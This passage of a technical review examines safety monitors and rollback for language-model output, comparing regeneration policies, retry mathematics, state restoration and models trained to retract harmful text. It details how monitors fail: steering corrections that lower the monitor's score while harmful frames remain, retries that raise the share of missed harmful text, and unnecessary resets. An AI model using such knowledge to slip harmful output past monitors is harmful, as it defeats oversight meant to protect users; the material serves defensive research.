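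The best rollback depth also depends on what the system changes when it rolls back. A correction vector computed for a specific token works best at that token. A system that only resamples has to go back to a point where a better continuation is reasonably likely. A depth that works in one system may therefore fail in another, even if both monitor the same model.

Long rollbacks are less practical in a chat product than on a mathematics benchmark. At the speed Kavumba and colleagues measured for Llama 3 70B, rewriting 1,024 tokens takes over 100 seconds, and most of the deleted text would already have been on the user's screen.

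### Harmful content

All of these depth comparisons use mathematics or code, where success means a correct answer. With harmful content, a refusal or a warning can count as success, and writing one is much easier than solving a competition problem, so shallower rollbacks might be enough. In the bathroom example, nothing before the onset called for vinegar, so returning to the start of the sentence would probably be enough. But if a model has agreed to an openly harmful request and begun to list the steps, its first words already commit it to complying, and the system may have to go back to the start of the response.

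Measuring *s*(*d*) is also harder because there is no ground truth to check against. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) shows the risk of using the monitor to measure whether a correction worked. After an alarm, the system went back one chunk of video and regenerated it under a safe prompt, while pushing the model's activations away from a direction associated with harm. Over 359 interventions, the monitor's evidence fell back below the alarm threshold in 88.3% of cases, but the average number of harmful frames shown to viewers fell only from 46.25 to 40.74. The direction came from the same activations that the monitor reads, so the correction changed the monitor's score but left most of the harmful content in the video. If text systems have the same weakness, an estimate of *s*(*d*) based on the monitor's verdicts would be far too high, and the operator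 would choose too shallow a rollback.

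## What regeneration costs and what it lets through

Each regeneration gives the model another chance to write something acceptable, but it makes the user wait longer and adds to the risk that the monitor will miss something harmful.

### Five attempts with a 40-token buffer

The most complete measurements come from CARE, the system that withholds the latest tokens, deletes them after an alarm and has the model rewrite them. Hu and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BeaverTails, a benchmark for the safety and quality of responses. The buffer held 40 tokens, a guard model with 13 billion parameters checked the text every 20 tokens, and the system could intervene up to five times. They compared four ways to refill the buffer:

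- **Plain resampling** changes nothing and relies on chance.
- **Args decoding** adds the guard's own safety score to the ten most probable tokens at each step.
- **Contrastive decoding** subtracts the preferences of an uncensored version of the model.
- **Self-critique** shows the model its response and asks for a short criticism that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The criticism becomes the start of the new buffer.

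| Method | Harmful responses | Quality | Waiting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 12.28% | not comparable | none |
| Plain resampling | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Args decoding | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Contrastive decoding, full strength | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Self-critique | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Quality is the win rate against GPT-4o's answers, as judged by GPT-4o. Waiting tokens are the 40 that fill the buffer at the start plus 40 for each regeneration.

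Plain resampling removed less than a fifth of the harmful responses, which fits the result for MGT-B, where rollback alone did no better than ordinary generation. It also made users wait longest, because failed attempts lead to more attempts. The wait averaged 66 tokens, but ranged from 40 for a response without an alarm to 240 for one that used all five attempts. If every response that stayed harmful used all five, those responses account for about three quarters of the regenerations.

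The real waits are longer because these figures leave out the time the guard takes to run and the time the model takes to process the request for a critique. The guard is almost twice the size of the model it checks.

Most of the benefit of self-critique comes from its first few words. When Hu and colleagues inserted only the opening phrase and let the model continue, 6.09% of responses were harmful. This achieved 72% of self-critique's improvement over plain resampling. An opening with "...wait..." worked about as well as the apology. Such a phrase probably makes the model more likely to change course, much as a harmful opening makes it more likely to continue harmfully.

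The user doesn't see the deleted text but does see the apology. In one published example, a user asks how to find out where a girl they like lives. The model apologises three times in the middle of its suggestions, and twice goes back to recommending mutual friends and social media. (Some models trained to retract their own text write a reset token instead, which software can hide.)

The harmful response rates are probably too low, because the same classifier served as the guard and scored the finished responses. Harm that it can't recognise triggers no alarm and isn't counted in the results. The remaining 4.53% must therefore be mostly harm that the guard detected but the system failed to remove. After the last failed attempt, CARE lets the model continue. Hu and colleagues suggest that a future version could refuse instead.

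### A larger buffer or more retries

An operator willing to make users wait longer can allow more retries or withhold more text. Hu and colleagues tried both with self-critique. With a short buffer (the paper gives its length as 20 tokens in one place and 40 in another) and up to 28 retries, the share of harmful responses levelled off near 4.5%. With a single retry and buffers of 20 to 60 tokens, it fell to about 1% at 120 waiting tokens. Quality declined gradually in both cases.

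The figure of 120 is hard to interpret as an average. It is the longest wait possible with a 60-token buffer and one retry, so the average could only be that high if every response triggered an alarm. The axis may show the maximum wait instead.

The advantage of the larger buffer is plausible, but the experiment can't show where it comes from, because buffer size changes several things at once, including how much text the guard reads before release and how far the system rolls back. By the exposure budget, if generation pauses for each check, a buffer of *b* tokens checked every *b*/2 tokens is certain to contain the onset only if the guard needs at most *b*/2 tokens to recognise the harm (10 tokens for a buffer of 20, 30 for a buffer of 60). If the guard needs more, the start of the harmful passage can remain after the rollback, and every retry continues from it.

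CARE also cuts off any critique longer than the buffer. Twenty tokens are enough for an apology but may not be enough to explain what the model should write instead. Varying the rollback depth while keeping the buffer fixed would separate the effect of rollback depth from the effect of this limit.

### One correction for the rest of the response

Hu and colleagues also tested a variant that intervenes only once. After the first alarm, the system rolls back, applies contrastive decoding to the rest of the response and stops checking. A contrastive decoding strength of 0 means plain resampling.

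| Strength | Harmful, full version | Harmful, single intervention | Quality, full version | Quality, single intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.06% | 10.72% | 58.34 | 57.44 |
| 0.5 | 9.17% | 9.53% | 57.70 | 57.78 |
| 1 | 4.57% | 3.54% | 49.63 | 45.41 |

The first row shows that extra retries achieve little if nothing else changes. Resampling once without further checks reduced the share of harmful responses from 12.28% to 10.72%. Continued monitoring with up to four more attempts reduced it only to 10.06%.

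At full strength, the single-intervention variant was safer than the full version. The full version returns to ordinary generation once the guard accepts the new buffer, so the model can drift back to the harmful content. The variant keeps correcting until the end, which also explains its lower quality. Its average wait was 39.9 tokens, no more than the initial buffer, presumably because the system can immediately show text that won't be checked.

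### Why retrying delivers more bad text

Suppose each attempt is bad with probability *p*. The monitor misses a bad attempt with probability *m* and raises a false alarm on a clean one with probability *f*. For an openly harmful request, let *p* = 0.9, *m* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.05. An attempt can then end in one of three ways:

- It is bad and the monitor misses it: *pm* = 9%.
- It is clean and the monitor passes it: (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) = 9.5%.
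- The monitor raises an alarm: the remaining 81.5%, which we can call *r*.

If the system stops at the first alarm, it delivers bad text with probability *pm*, or 9%. If it retries after every alarm, the second attempt adds *r* · *pm*, the third adds *r*² · *pm*, and so on. The sum is *pm* / (1 − *r*), so

P(bad text delivered) = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

With these values, that is 0.09 / 0.185, or 49%. The system accepts 18.5% of attempts, so it needs 5.4 attempts on average. With a 40-token buffer and Llama 3 70B at the speed Kavumba and colleagues measured, the 4.4 regenerations take about 17 seconds. The monitor is equally accurate under both policies, but retrying delivers more bad text because it replaces harmless interruptions with new attempts, and nearly half of the attempts the system accepts are misses.

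A cap on the number of attempts limits the damage only if the system refuses afterwards:

| Policy | Bad text | Clean text | Refusal or stop | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first alarm | 9% | 9.5% | 81.5% | 1 |
| Up to five attempts, then refuse | 31% | 33% | 36% | 3.5 |
| Up to five attempts, then show the last one | 67% | 33% | none | 3.5 |
| Retry until accepted | 49% | 51% | none | 5.4 |

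The third policy is the worst because the last attempt has just triggered an alarm, so it is almost certainly bad. CARE does something similar when it lets the model continue after its final attempt.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same result for systems that generate several answers and submit one that a verifier accepts. If *a* is the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all, then *N* attempts yield a correct answer with probability

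(*a* / *s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>)

More attempts bring this closer to *a*/*s* but never above it. In the example, *a*/*s* is 0.095 / 0.185, or 51%, and the other 49% of accepted attempts are bad. The earlier estimate, *d*/*s*(*d*), assumed that the system can detect when a regeneration has succeeded, but an imperfect monitor sometimes accepts a failed attempt and ends the retries.

False alarms also raise the share of accepted text that is bad, because they discard clean attempts. If *f* were 0.5 instead of 0.05, that share would be 64%.

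### Each alarm says something about the request

For an ordinary request, retries are almost harmless. With *p* = 0.01 and the same monitor, about 0.1% of the delivered text is bad whether or not the system retries. But the operator doesn't know *p* in advance, and requests that trigger alarms are more likely to be dangerous.

Suppose 95% of requests have *p* = 0.01 and the other 5% have *p* = 0.9. The share of accepted responses that are bad is then 0.6% at the first attempt, 6% at the second, 33% at the third, and 47% at the fourth. The first retry mostly helps ordinary requests whose answers the monitor wrongly rejected. By the third retry, nearly all the remaining requests are from the dangerous 5%, so retrying mainly adds chances for a bad response to get past the monitor.

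In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write up to 200 programs for each task, accepted the first one that passed a basic set of tests, and checked it with a more thorough set. The tasks that took many attempts tended to be the hard ones, where wrong programs were more likely to pass the basic tests. When accepting a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. When that penalty was larger than the reward for a right program, the best number could be zero.

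Missing harmful content is usually much worse than losing one helpful answer, which suggests allowing one or two retries and then refusing. The exact number depends on how common dangerous requests are and how often the monitor interrupts ordinary answers.

### When attempts or errors are alike

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but in a rollback they all share the user's request and the text before the cut. The monitor's errors may also depend on the request. The next table keeps the averages of *p* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.1 and shows how much bad text the system delivers in three cases:

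| | Stop at first alarm | Up to five attempts, then refuse | Retry until accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts and errors independent | 9% | 31% | 49% |
| 90% of requests always lead to bad attempts, the rest never do | 9% | 37% | 90% |
| The monitor misses all bad attempts on 10% of requests, none on the rest | 9% | 9% | 9% |

If every attempt at a request is bad, an attempt is accepted only when the monitor misses it. With unlimited retries, every such request therefore ends in bad text, after ten attempts on average. But if misses depend on the request, the monitor may catch every bad attempt at a given one. Retrying then never gets bad text through, and the system eventually delivers clean text or refuses.

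CARE's small gain from extra resampling suggests that attempts at the same request are very similar. Iyengar found the same pattern in mathematics. Llama 3 8B solved an average problem 27% of the time. If all problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured rate was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to a second model may not help much either, since the success rates of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on the same problems had a 0.80 correlation.

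It is less clear what the misses depend on. If they depend on the wording, which changes with each attempt, the first two rows are the better guide. An operator could find out by regenerating responses to the same requests many times and checking whether the misses cluster on particular requests.

A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an attempt must pass two monitors, each with the error rates from the example. If their errors are independent, the share of bad text under unlimited retries falls from 49% to 9%, although the system then needs about ten attempts. If both miss the same text, the share doesn't fall. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Majority voting among the judges lowered the best achievable precision on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult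 science questions.

Changing the model's behaviour between attempts can help more than adding checks. If a correction after the first alarm lowered *p* from 0.9 to 0.3, retrying until acceptance would deliver bad text in 13% of cases instead of 49%. This is probably why self-critique did so much better than plain resampling in CARE. But a correction that uses the guard's score, as Args decoding does, can also steer the model towards harmful text that the guard misses.

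### Learning from rejected attempts

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) is an early system that uses rejected attempts to choose the next one. It needs no separate monitor or training, because the model judges its own text. The model answers a multiple-choice question about whether the response is harmful, then answers it again with the options swapped to cancel any preference for an option's position.

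The model proposes several short continuations of the text it has settled on so far. The system follows one, has the model score the result, and rewinds to the starting point. It uses the score to update the value of every step on that path and of similar continuations it hasn't tried. If "To rob a bank" gets a bad score, for example, the value of "For robbing" drops too. In the next search, the system favours continuations with high values or those it has rarely explored. After enough searches, it commits to the continuation it visited most often and moves on.

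Li and colleagues tested RAIN on sensitive questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. They compared it with writing 500 complete responses and letting the model pick the best one:

| Model | Accuracy of self-evaluation | Harmless, one response | Harmless, best of 500 | Harmless, RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
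| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

For the two small models, 500 attempts achieved almost nothing, because their judgements were barely better than guesses. Likewise, in the retry formula, if the monitor accepts bad and clean text equally often (*m* = 1 − *f*), the share of bad text stays at *p* however often the system retries.

With the 30-billion-parameter model, RAIN removed most of the harmful responses and took 4.4 times as long as ordinary generation, whereas the best-of-500 method took 500 times as long and removed only a third. The tests used base models without the safety training that chat models now receive, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current products. The advantage of guided retries over blind ones seems more likely to hold for those products.

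### Repeating until the score is high enough

Some systems use a numerical score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. They discard the whole response and write a new one until the score reaches a threshold, a procedure known as *rewind-and-repeat*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, worked out what it does to the model's output. If a response reaches the threshold with probability *w*, then:

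- the system needs 1/*w* attempts on average;
- each acceptable response becomes 1/*w* times as likely as before, and all others become impossible;
- the output scores higher than a fresh response from the original model with probability 1 − *w*/2, counting ties as half;
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model is ln(1/*w*) nats.

The second point also explains the retry formula. Rejecting responses leaves the model unchanged and only redistributes probability among responses that pass, including bad ones that the monitor misses. In the earlier example *w* is 0.185, so those bad responses become 5.4 times as likely, rising from 9% to 49%.

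In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested rewind-and-repeat on a dataset of helpful dialogue. They set the threshold at the 85th percentile of the original model's scores on the same prompt and allowed at most 32 attempts. By definition, 15% of the original model's responses pass, so it needs 6.7 attempts on average and fails all 32 in about 0.6% of cases.

At that threshold, the output beats a fresh response 92.5% of the time. Writing seven responses and keeping the best takes about the same amount of computing and gives at most 87.5%. However, rewind-and-repeat moves the output further from the original model, by 1.9 nats compared with at most 1.1. Beirami and colleagues conclude that rewind-and-repeat raises scores more for a given amount of computing, while best-of-*n* raises them more for a given change in the model's behaviour.

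Balashankar and colleagues trained models with a reward designed for selection after generation. These models did better under rewind-and-repeat than models trained in other ways, so a developer who plans to use retries may benefit from accounting for them during training.

A percentile threshold would be a poor safety rule, though. It passes the top 15% of responses to every prompt, which keeps the number of attempts predictable, but it does so even when all of the model's responses to a request are harmful. A safety system needs a fixed standard, which makes the number of attempts vary with the request.

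### What the system has to restore

All these methods rely on the system being able to return to exactly the chosen point. To do this, it must drop the deleted tokens' cache entries and also handle several other things correctly.

**The sampling state.** Many systems penalise words that the model has already used, as CARE's test setup does. After a rollback, the deleted words must no longer count, or the penalty will distort the replacement. If the output must follow a format such as JSON, the software that enforces the format must also return to its earlier position. The random number generator is an exception, because if the system restores it too and changes nothing else, the model will write the same text again.

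A text monitor has its own cache, and many monitors also keep a running total, such as a count of flagged tokens or a smoothed score. In the museum example, the CUSUM total was 6.0, above the threshold of 4.6, when the monitor raised its alarm at "parking". If the system deletes the invented claim but leaves the total unchanged, the monitor will probably raise another alarm at the first new token.

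Setting the total to zero isn't always right either. If the system deletes only "valet parking", the text still contains "offering free", where the total was 3.2, and a reset would discard the evidence against those two words. It is safer to save the monitor's state after each token and restore the copy from the last token kept. A total or a counter takes a few bytes, and even a monitor with a memory vector, such as Kelp, needs little space.

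**Recurrent layers** take the most resources to restore. At each token, a typical recurrent layer shrinks its old state and adds something new. Suppose the state is a single number that the layer halves before adding the next input. If the state is now 8, it could have been 10 before an input of 3, or 6 before an input of 5. The system can't recover the earlier state from the current one alone, so it needs saved information.

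vLLM saves a full copy of the state for each token it may have to take back. In Nemotron-3-Super, one layer's state takes up 4 MiB per response, so copies for a 40-token buffer would need 160 MiB per layer. With many users at once, that could fill a large part of the chip's memory. The copies also take time to write.

*ReplaySSM* replaces most of these copies with a record of what went into the state. It saves a full copy, called a checkpoint, about every 16 tokens, and in between stores only the much smaller inputs. For a simple recurrent layer, the state *h* tokens after the checkpoint is

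*S*<sub>h</sub> = γ<sub>h</sub> *S*<sub>checkpoint</sub> + the sum of the *h* inputs since then, each reduced according to its age

where γ<sub>h</sub> is the total shrinkage over those *h* tokens. To take back the last five tokens, the system leaves out the last five inputs. It doesn't have to reverse any calculation, and the result matches the earlier state apart from rounding.

The system can roll back only as far as the latest checkpoint, because it discards older inputs once it has added them to the state. That is enough for speculative decoding, which usually rejects a few tokens at a time, but a 40-token rollback such as CARE's would go past the checkpoint. To support it, an operator could keep the three previous checkpoints and the inputs between them. These would take about 16 MiB per layer plus the inputs, a tenth of the space for 40 full copies, and the system would have to replay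 at most 15 inputs. *ReplaySSM* doesn't test such long rollbacks.

According to *ReplaySSM*, models that combine recurrent and attention layers include Nemotron-3, Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. In such a model, the system has to restore both kinds of layer to the same token.

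## Models trained to retract their own text

A developer can train the language model to retract its own text instead of running a separate monitor. The developer adds a special token to the vocabulary, and the surrounding software deletes text whenever the model generates that token. The model computes the special token's probability at every step, along with every other token's, so the check interval is one token and the verdict lag is zero. Detection can still be delayed, because the model may write many undesired tokens before it generates the special one.

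### A backspace token

In *SequenceMatch*, an early example, Cundy and Ermon (2023) gave Llama 2 7B a backspace token that deletes the token before it. They wanted to improve generated text in general, because once a model picks an odd token, its input no longer resembles its training text and its next choices tend to get worse. To teach the model to use the backspace, they occasionally inserted a random token into ordinary training text, followed by a backspace and the correct continuation. They also replaced the usual loss, which measures only how well the model predicts real text, with one that compares real text with a mixture of real text and the model's own output.

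Each backspace rolls back one token. In four arithmetic problems with wrong digits planted in the answer, the model deleted those digits every time. The paper reports three correct final answers, but only two of the four match the listed solutions. For 4354 + 33 in base 8, the model ended with 4417 instead of 4407.

On ordinary text, the model scored 0.91 on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing with a maximum of 1. Standard training gave 0.85, and standard training with backspace examples gave 0.84, so the backspace token didn't help without the new loss. Removing a long passage with the token is slow, since deleting 40 tokens takes 40 backspaces.

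### Discarding the whole response

In the method of Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, a single reset token discards everything the model has written so far. Training has two stages. For the first, each example has a harmful request *x*, an unsafe response *y*<sup>−</sup> and a safe response *y*<sup>+</sup>. Zhang and colleagues cut the unsafe response at random points until a guard model, Llama Guard 2, classified the part before the cut as unsafe. The loss is

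*L* = −ln *p*(reset, *y*<sup>+</sup> | *x*, opening of *y*<sup>−</sup>) − ln *p*(*y*<sup>+</sup> | *x*)

The first term trains the model to reset after an unsafe opening and then answer safely. The second is ordinary training on the safe response. The unsafe opening appears only as input, so the training doesn't make it more likely.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one. There are two kinds of pairs:

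- An unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe response is preferred to the full unsafe response.
- A safe response is preferred to a safe opening followed by a reset and an unsafe response.

In one published example, a user asks for a manifesto urging workers to violence. The trained Llama 3 8B writes "Sure," followed by the reset token, then asks the user to explain the request "in a non-violent way". The software deletes "Sure," from the output but leaves it in the model's input, so it doesn't need to restore any cached state. This would also make the method easier to use with recurrent layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that keeping the bad opening in the input can help the model write a safer response. They assume at most one reset per response, because the text after a reset was almost always safe.

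They tested two models on 1,033 harmful requests and compared them with versions trained on the same data without resets:

| Model | Unsafe, no resets | Unsafe, first stage only | Unsafe, both stages | Responses with a reset, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.8% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.2% | 4.8% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

The first stage achieved little because the models rarely reset after it (2.4% of responses for Gemma and 0.2% for Llama). These figures come from runs that always picked the most probable token. With random sampling, the gap for Llama widened to 14.4% against 2.8%. Choosing the safer of two responses from the ordinary model still left more harm than taking a single response from the model with resets. However, Llama Guard 2 filtered the training data, located the unsafe openings and judged the results, so the unsafe rates are probably too low,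 as in CARE.

Many of the resets seem to have been unnecessary. Llama reset half of its responses, although the version without resets was unsafe only 5.2% of the time. In one case, the model declined to write a tutorial on fake news, reset, and declined again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge such false alarms but don't report their rate. The second kind of training pair may be partly responsible. Its rejected response contains both an unneeded reset and unsafe text, so the model can learn to avoid the unsafe text but still reset. A pair in which both responses end safely would discourage the reset, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try this.

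On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation marked out of 10, rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama and fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma. The paper gives no count of added tokens. On the harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first word of the final response, and the system delivered 12% less usable text per second.

An operator can make resets rarer by subtracting a constant from the reset token's logit, the raw score that the model converts to a probability. Subtracting 5 removed most of the extra wait with little loss of safety. Subtracting 20, which divides the odds of a reset by almost 500 million, doubled the unsafe rate to about 3%. That is still below the 5.2% baseline, so part of the benefit probably comes from the training rather than from the resets.

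### Replacing one passage

Discarding the whole response makes sense when the model should have refused the request. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *BSAFE* that this wastes good text when the violation is small, such as a single offensive comment in pages of correct code. Their method replaces only the faulty passage.

One of their examples is an answer about leadership that contains the sentence "He is smart and confident", which assumes that leaders are men. After such a sentence, a BSAFE model is supposed to continue as follows:

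1. It writes a backtrack token, which can also name the type of violation.
2. It repeats the faulty passage word for word.
3. It writes a replace token, followed by "They are smart and confident."
4. It continues the answer.

The software uses the repeated passage to identify what to delete, wherever it is in the response. With a separate token for each type of violation, an operator can also turn off some corrections for certain users, such as medical researchers.

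To create training data, Sel and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers. The answers begin well, turn harmful at one or more points, and include a safe replacement for each harmful passage. For a faulty passage *y*<sup>−</sup> and its replacement *y*<sup>+</sup>, the loss is

*L* = −ln *p*(backtrack, *y*<sup>−</sup>, replace, *y*<sup>+</sup>, rest of the answer | *x*, text so far)

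This training teaches the model to produce harmful passages after a backtrack token, because the repeated copy is part of what the model learns to write, although Sel and colleagues say that the training doesn't teach it to generate such passages.

One test of the method used 100 responses with supplied openings that had already begun to turn harmful. The share of unsafe results fell from 52–69% to 6–9%, depending on the model. For Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 52% to 9%, compared with 45% for a method the paper calls resetting. Resetting comes from a different group and trains models to move from a harmful opening to a refusal, so the 45% may not apply to the reset token.

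Scores on two mathematics benchmarks changed by at most half a point. This is weak evidence about ordinary quality, because the training data included practice problems from both benchmarks. The paper doesn't measure unneeded retractions or added tokens.

### Stating how many tokens to delete

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (RLBF; Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) replaces the repeated passage with a number. The model writes one token that names the violation and another that gives the number of tokens to delete. In the leadership example, these would be "sexism" and "5", if each word counts as one token.

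Suppose an answer has 600 good tokens before those five faulty ones, and the model reacts as soon as the faulty sentence ends. The methods then waste very different amounts of text:

| Method | Tokens written but not kept |
|---|---|
| Reset token | 600 + 5 + 1 = 606 |
| BSAFE | 5 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 12 |
| Backspace token | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| RLBF | 5 + 2 = 7 |

As with the reset token, the software deletes the text only from the output, so the model can still read the faulty passage when it writes the replacement.

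RLBF also uses better training data than BSAFE. When chat answers were compared, a model trained on BSAFE's data won only 28.2% of the time against an ordinary chat model, a loss of quality that had not shown up in the mathematics tests. For RLBF, Sel and colleagues took good answers written by the model they were about to train and inserted a harmful passage where it fitted the context, so they knew exactly how much to delete and how the answer should continue. With this data, the model won 49.4% of the comparisons.

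The first training stage uses 300,000 such examples. The loss is cross-entropy on the violation token, the number and the rest of the original answer. The paper's formula leaves the inserted passage out of the model's input, which is presumably a mistake, because the model would then learn to delete good text.

In the second stage, the model writes its own responses, and a critic (another language model) checks them. Each response gets one reward at the end:

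| Did the model retract text? | What the critic finds | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No | no violation | +1 |
| No | a violation | −1 |
| Yes | the deleted text was harmless | −0.5 |
| Yes | the deleted text was harmful, and the result is safe, coherent and useful | +1 |
| Yes | the deleted text was harmful, but the result fails one of these tests | −0.2 |

The training compares several responses to the same request and makes those with higher rewards more likely.

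These rewards determine how sure the model should be before it retracts. Let *q* be the probability that the critic would call a passage harmful, and assume that every needed correction succeeds. Keeping the passage earns (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q* on average. Retracting it earns *q* − 0.5(1 − *q*) = 1.5*q* − 0.5. Retracting is better when *q* is above 1.5/3.5, or 43%. If half of the corrections fail, this threshold rises to 52%. An operator who considers harm much worse than an interruption would need different rewards to lower the threshold.

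The rewards do not depend on how quickly the model retracts. A retraction 300 tokens after the onset receives the same +1 as one after three tokens, provided that it removes the harm and the result is good. This may encourage some delay, since later tokens help the model judge the passage.

The reward discourages deleting too few tokens more than deleting too many. If the model deletes only three tokens in the leadership example, "He is" remains and the result is incoherent, which earns −0.2. But the model can delete the whole answer and still earn +1 by writing a good new one. The main protection against deleting too many tokens is the first training stage, where the number to delete is always exact.

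On harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations, the unsafe rate across five Gemma and Llama models fell from 24–28% to 1–2%, compared with 14–17% after the first stage alone. On responses with harmful material inserted partway through, the rate fell from 68–81% to 3–7%, and the first stage alone did equally well. RLBF also resisted several other kinds of attack well.

To test how much of the improvement depends on retraction, Sel and colleagues prevented a trained model from generating the retraction tokens. Its unsafe rate on LMSYS rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the ordinary model. This suggests that the model normally retracts about 17 of every 18 responses that would otherwise be unsafe. The estimate is rough because blocking the tokens can also change what the model writes next. The critic doesn't seem to need to be perfect, since the unsafe rate was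 2–4% with one that was 82% accurate instead of about 98%.

Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 0.3 points. The model is penalized for retracting harmless text, but the paper doesn't report how often it does so.

### How soon the retraction comes

None of these three safety papers measures how many tokens pass between the onset and the retraction token, but the token counts for RLBF allow a rough estimate. When Sel and colleagues replayed RLBF's corrections in BSAFE's format, each took 79.1 more tokens on average. The only difference is that BSAFE's format has the model repeat the faulty passage, so the average deletion must have been about 79 tokens.

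If those deletions began at the onset of the bad text, the average detection delay was about 78 tokens. If they also removed some good text, the delay was shorter. Sel and colleagues suggest a small buffer to hide retractions from the user. At the speeds they assume for hosted models, a 79-token buffer would delay the first word by roughly three to four seconds and still be too short for the longer deletions.

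The training examples may be one reason for long delays. Zhang and colleagues cut unsafe responses at random points, which can be far beyond the onset of the unsafe text. In the RLBF examples, the retraction follows a complete harmful passage. Neither method specifically trains the model to react to the first undesired token.

The nearest thing to a direct measurement comes from Diab (2026), in *Reviser*, which describes small models that can insert text, move a cursor and delete. During training, Diab put a wrong token from nearby text before about 5% of the tokens and had the model delete it immediately. Diab then planted single tokens and measured the probability that the model's next action was a deletion:

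| Planted token | Probability of immediate deletion |
|---|---|
| Repeat of the token before it | 0.85–0.87 |
| Wrong token from nearby text, as in training | 0.51–0.53 |
| Random token | 0.14–0.19 |
| Plausible substitute | 0.05 |
| Correct token | 0.04 |

The models reacted quickly to obvious mistakes but hardly distinguished the correct token from a plausible substitute, which is the kind of mistake a good language model is most likely to make.

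When the training examples delayed the deletion by one token, the probability of immediately deleting a repeated token fell from 0.82 to 0.01. Text quality also seemed to decline. Perplexity under GPT-2, where lower is better, was 25.6 and 27.5 in two runs with immediate deletion, 29.1 with a delay of one token, and 34.6 when deletion came only after the last token. Diab didn't test whether the models deleted the errors later, and the models have only 100 million parameters. Still, the results suggest that a developer who wants early retractions should train with the deletion token right after the error's onset.

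*SafeRI* (2026) trains models that read both text and images to redirect a risky response instead of retracting it. It cuts each training response just before the first clearly risky token and trains the model to continue safely from there. If the model intervenes late, the earlier text stays in place.

Delays for retraction tokens would be fairly easy to measure, because the token's probability at each step can serve as a monitor's score. *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar token this way, raising an alarm when its probability passes 0.1% or 1%, depending on the model. That token marks harmful text but deletes nothing. With thresholds set for the same false alarm rate, researchers could compare these tokens' delays directly with those of text monitors and probes.

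### Recognising what the model failed to avoid

One objection to all of these methods is that if training failed to stop a model from writing something harmful or false, the model may also fail to recognise the problem a few tokens later. A separate monitor is more likely to make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues reply that judging text can be easier than avoiding writing it, because more of the text is available when the model judges it.

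*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this reply. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, then judged its own answers and tried again. It rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its correct ones, so about five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt. The software always picked the most probable token, so the improvement didn't come from random resampling.

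The model also seems to judge its answers using information that it didn't use when it chose them. Among the wrong answers, the probability it had originally given to each answer predicted which ones it would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.48). The confidence it stated afterwards was a better predictor (AUROC 0.74).

The clearest evidence for the objection comes from Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, then compared how often the model reached the right answer:

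blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

The 14 models without special training in reasoning recovered from errors in their own text 64.5% less often, on average, than from the same errors in a user's message. At that average, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own text.

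But this blind spot seems to depend largely on training. Ordinary training datasets contain very few examples of a writer correcting a mistake. Datasets for reasoning models contain many, and those models had little or no blind spot. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 responses, many of which contained corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training, and a similar opening also helped in CARE. Retraction training also supplies examples of correction, so the failures of untrained models are weak evidence of how well it can work.

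Most of these errors were planted, however. When Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them in a user's message. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge, which a retraction token can't supply. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) points to the same limit. In its experiments, models seldom retracted wrong answers, and failed to do so when their internal states represented the answer as correct. This was also true after further training.

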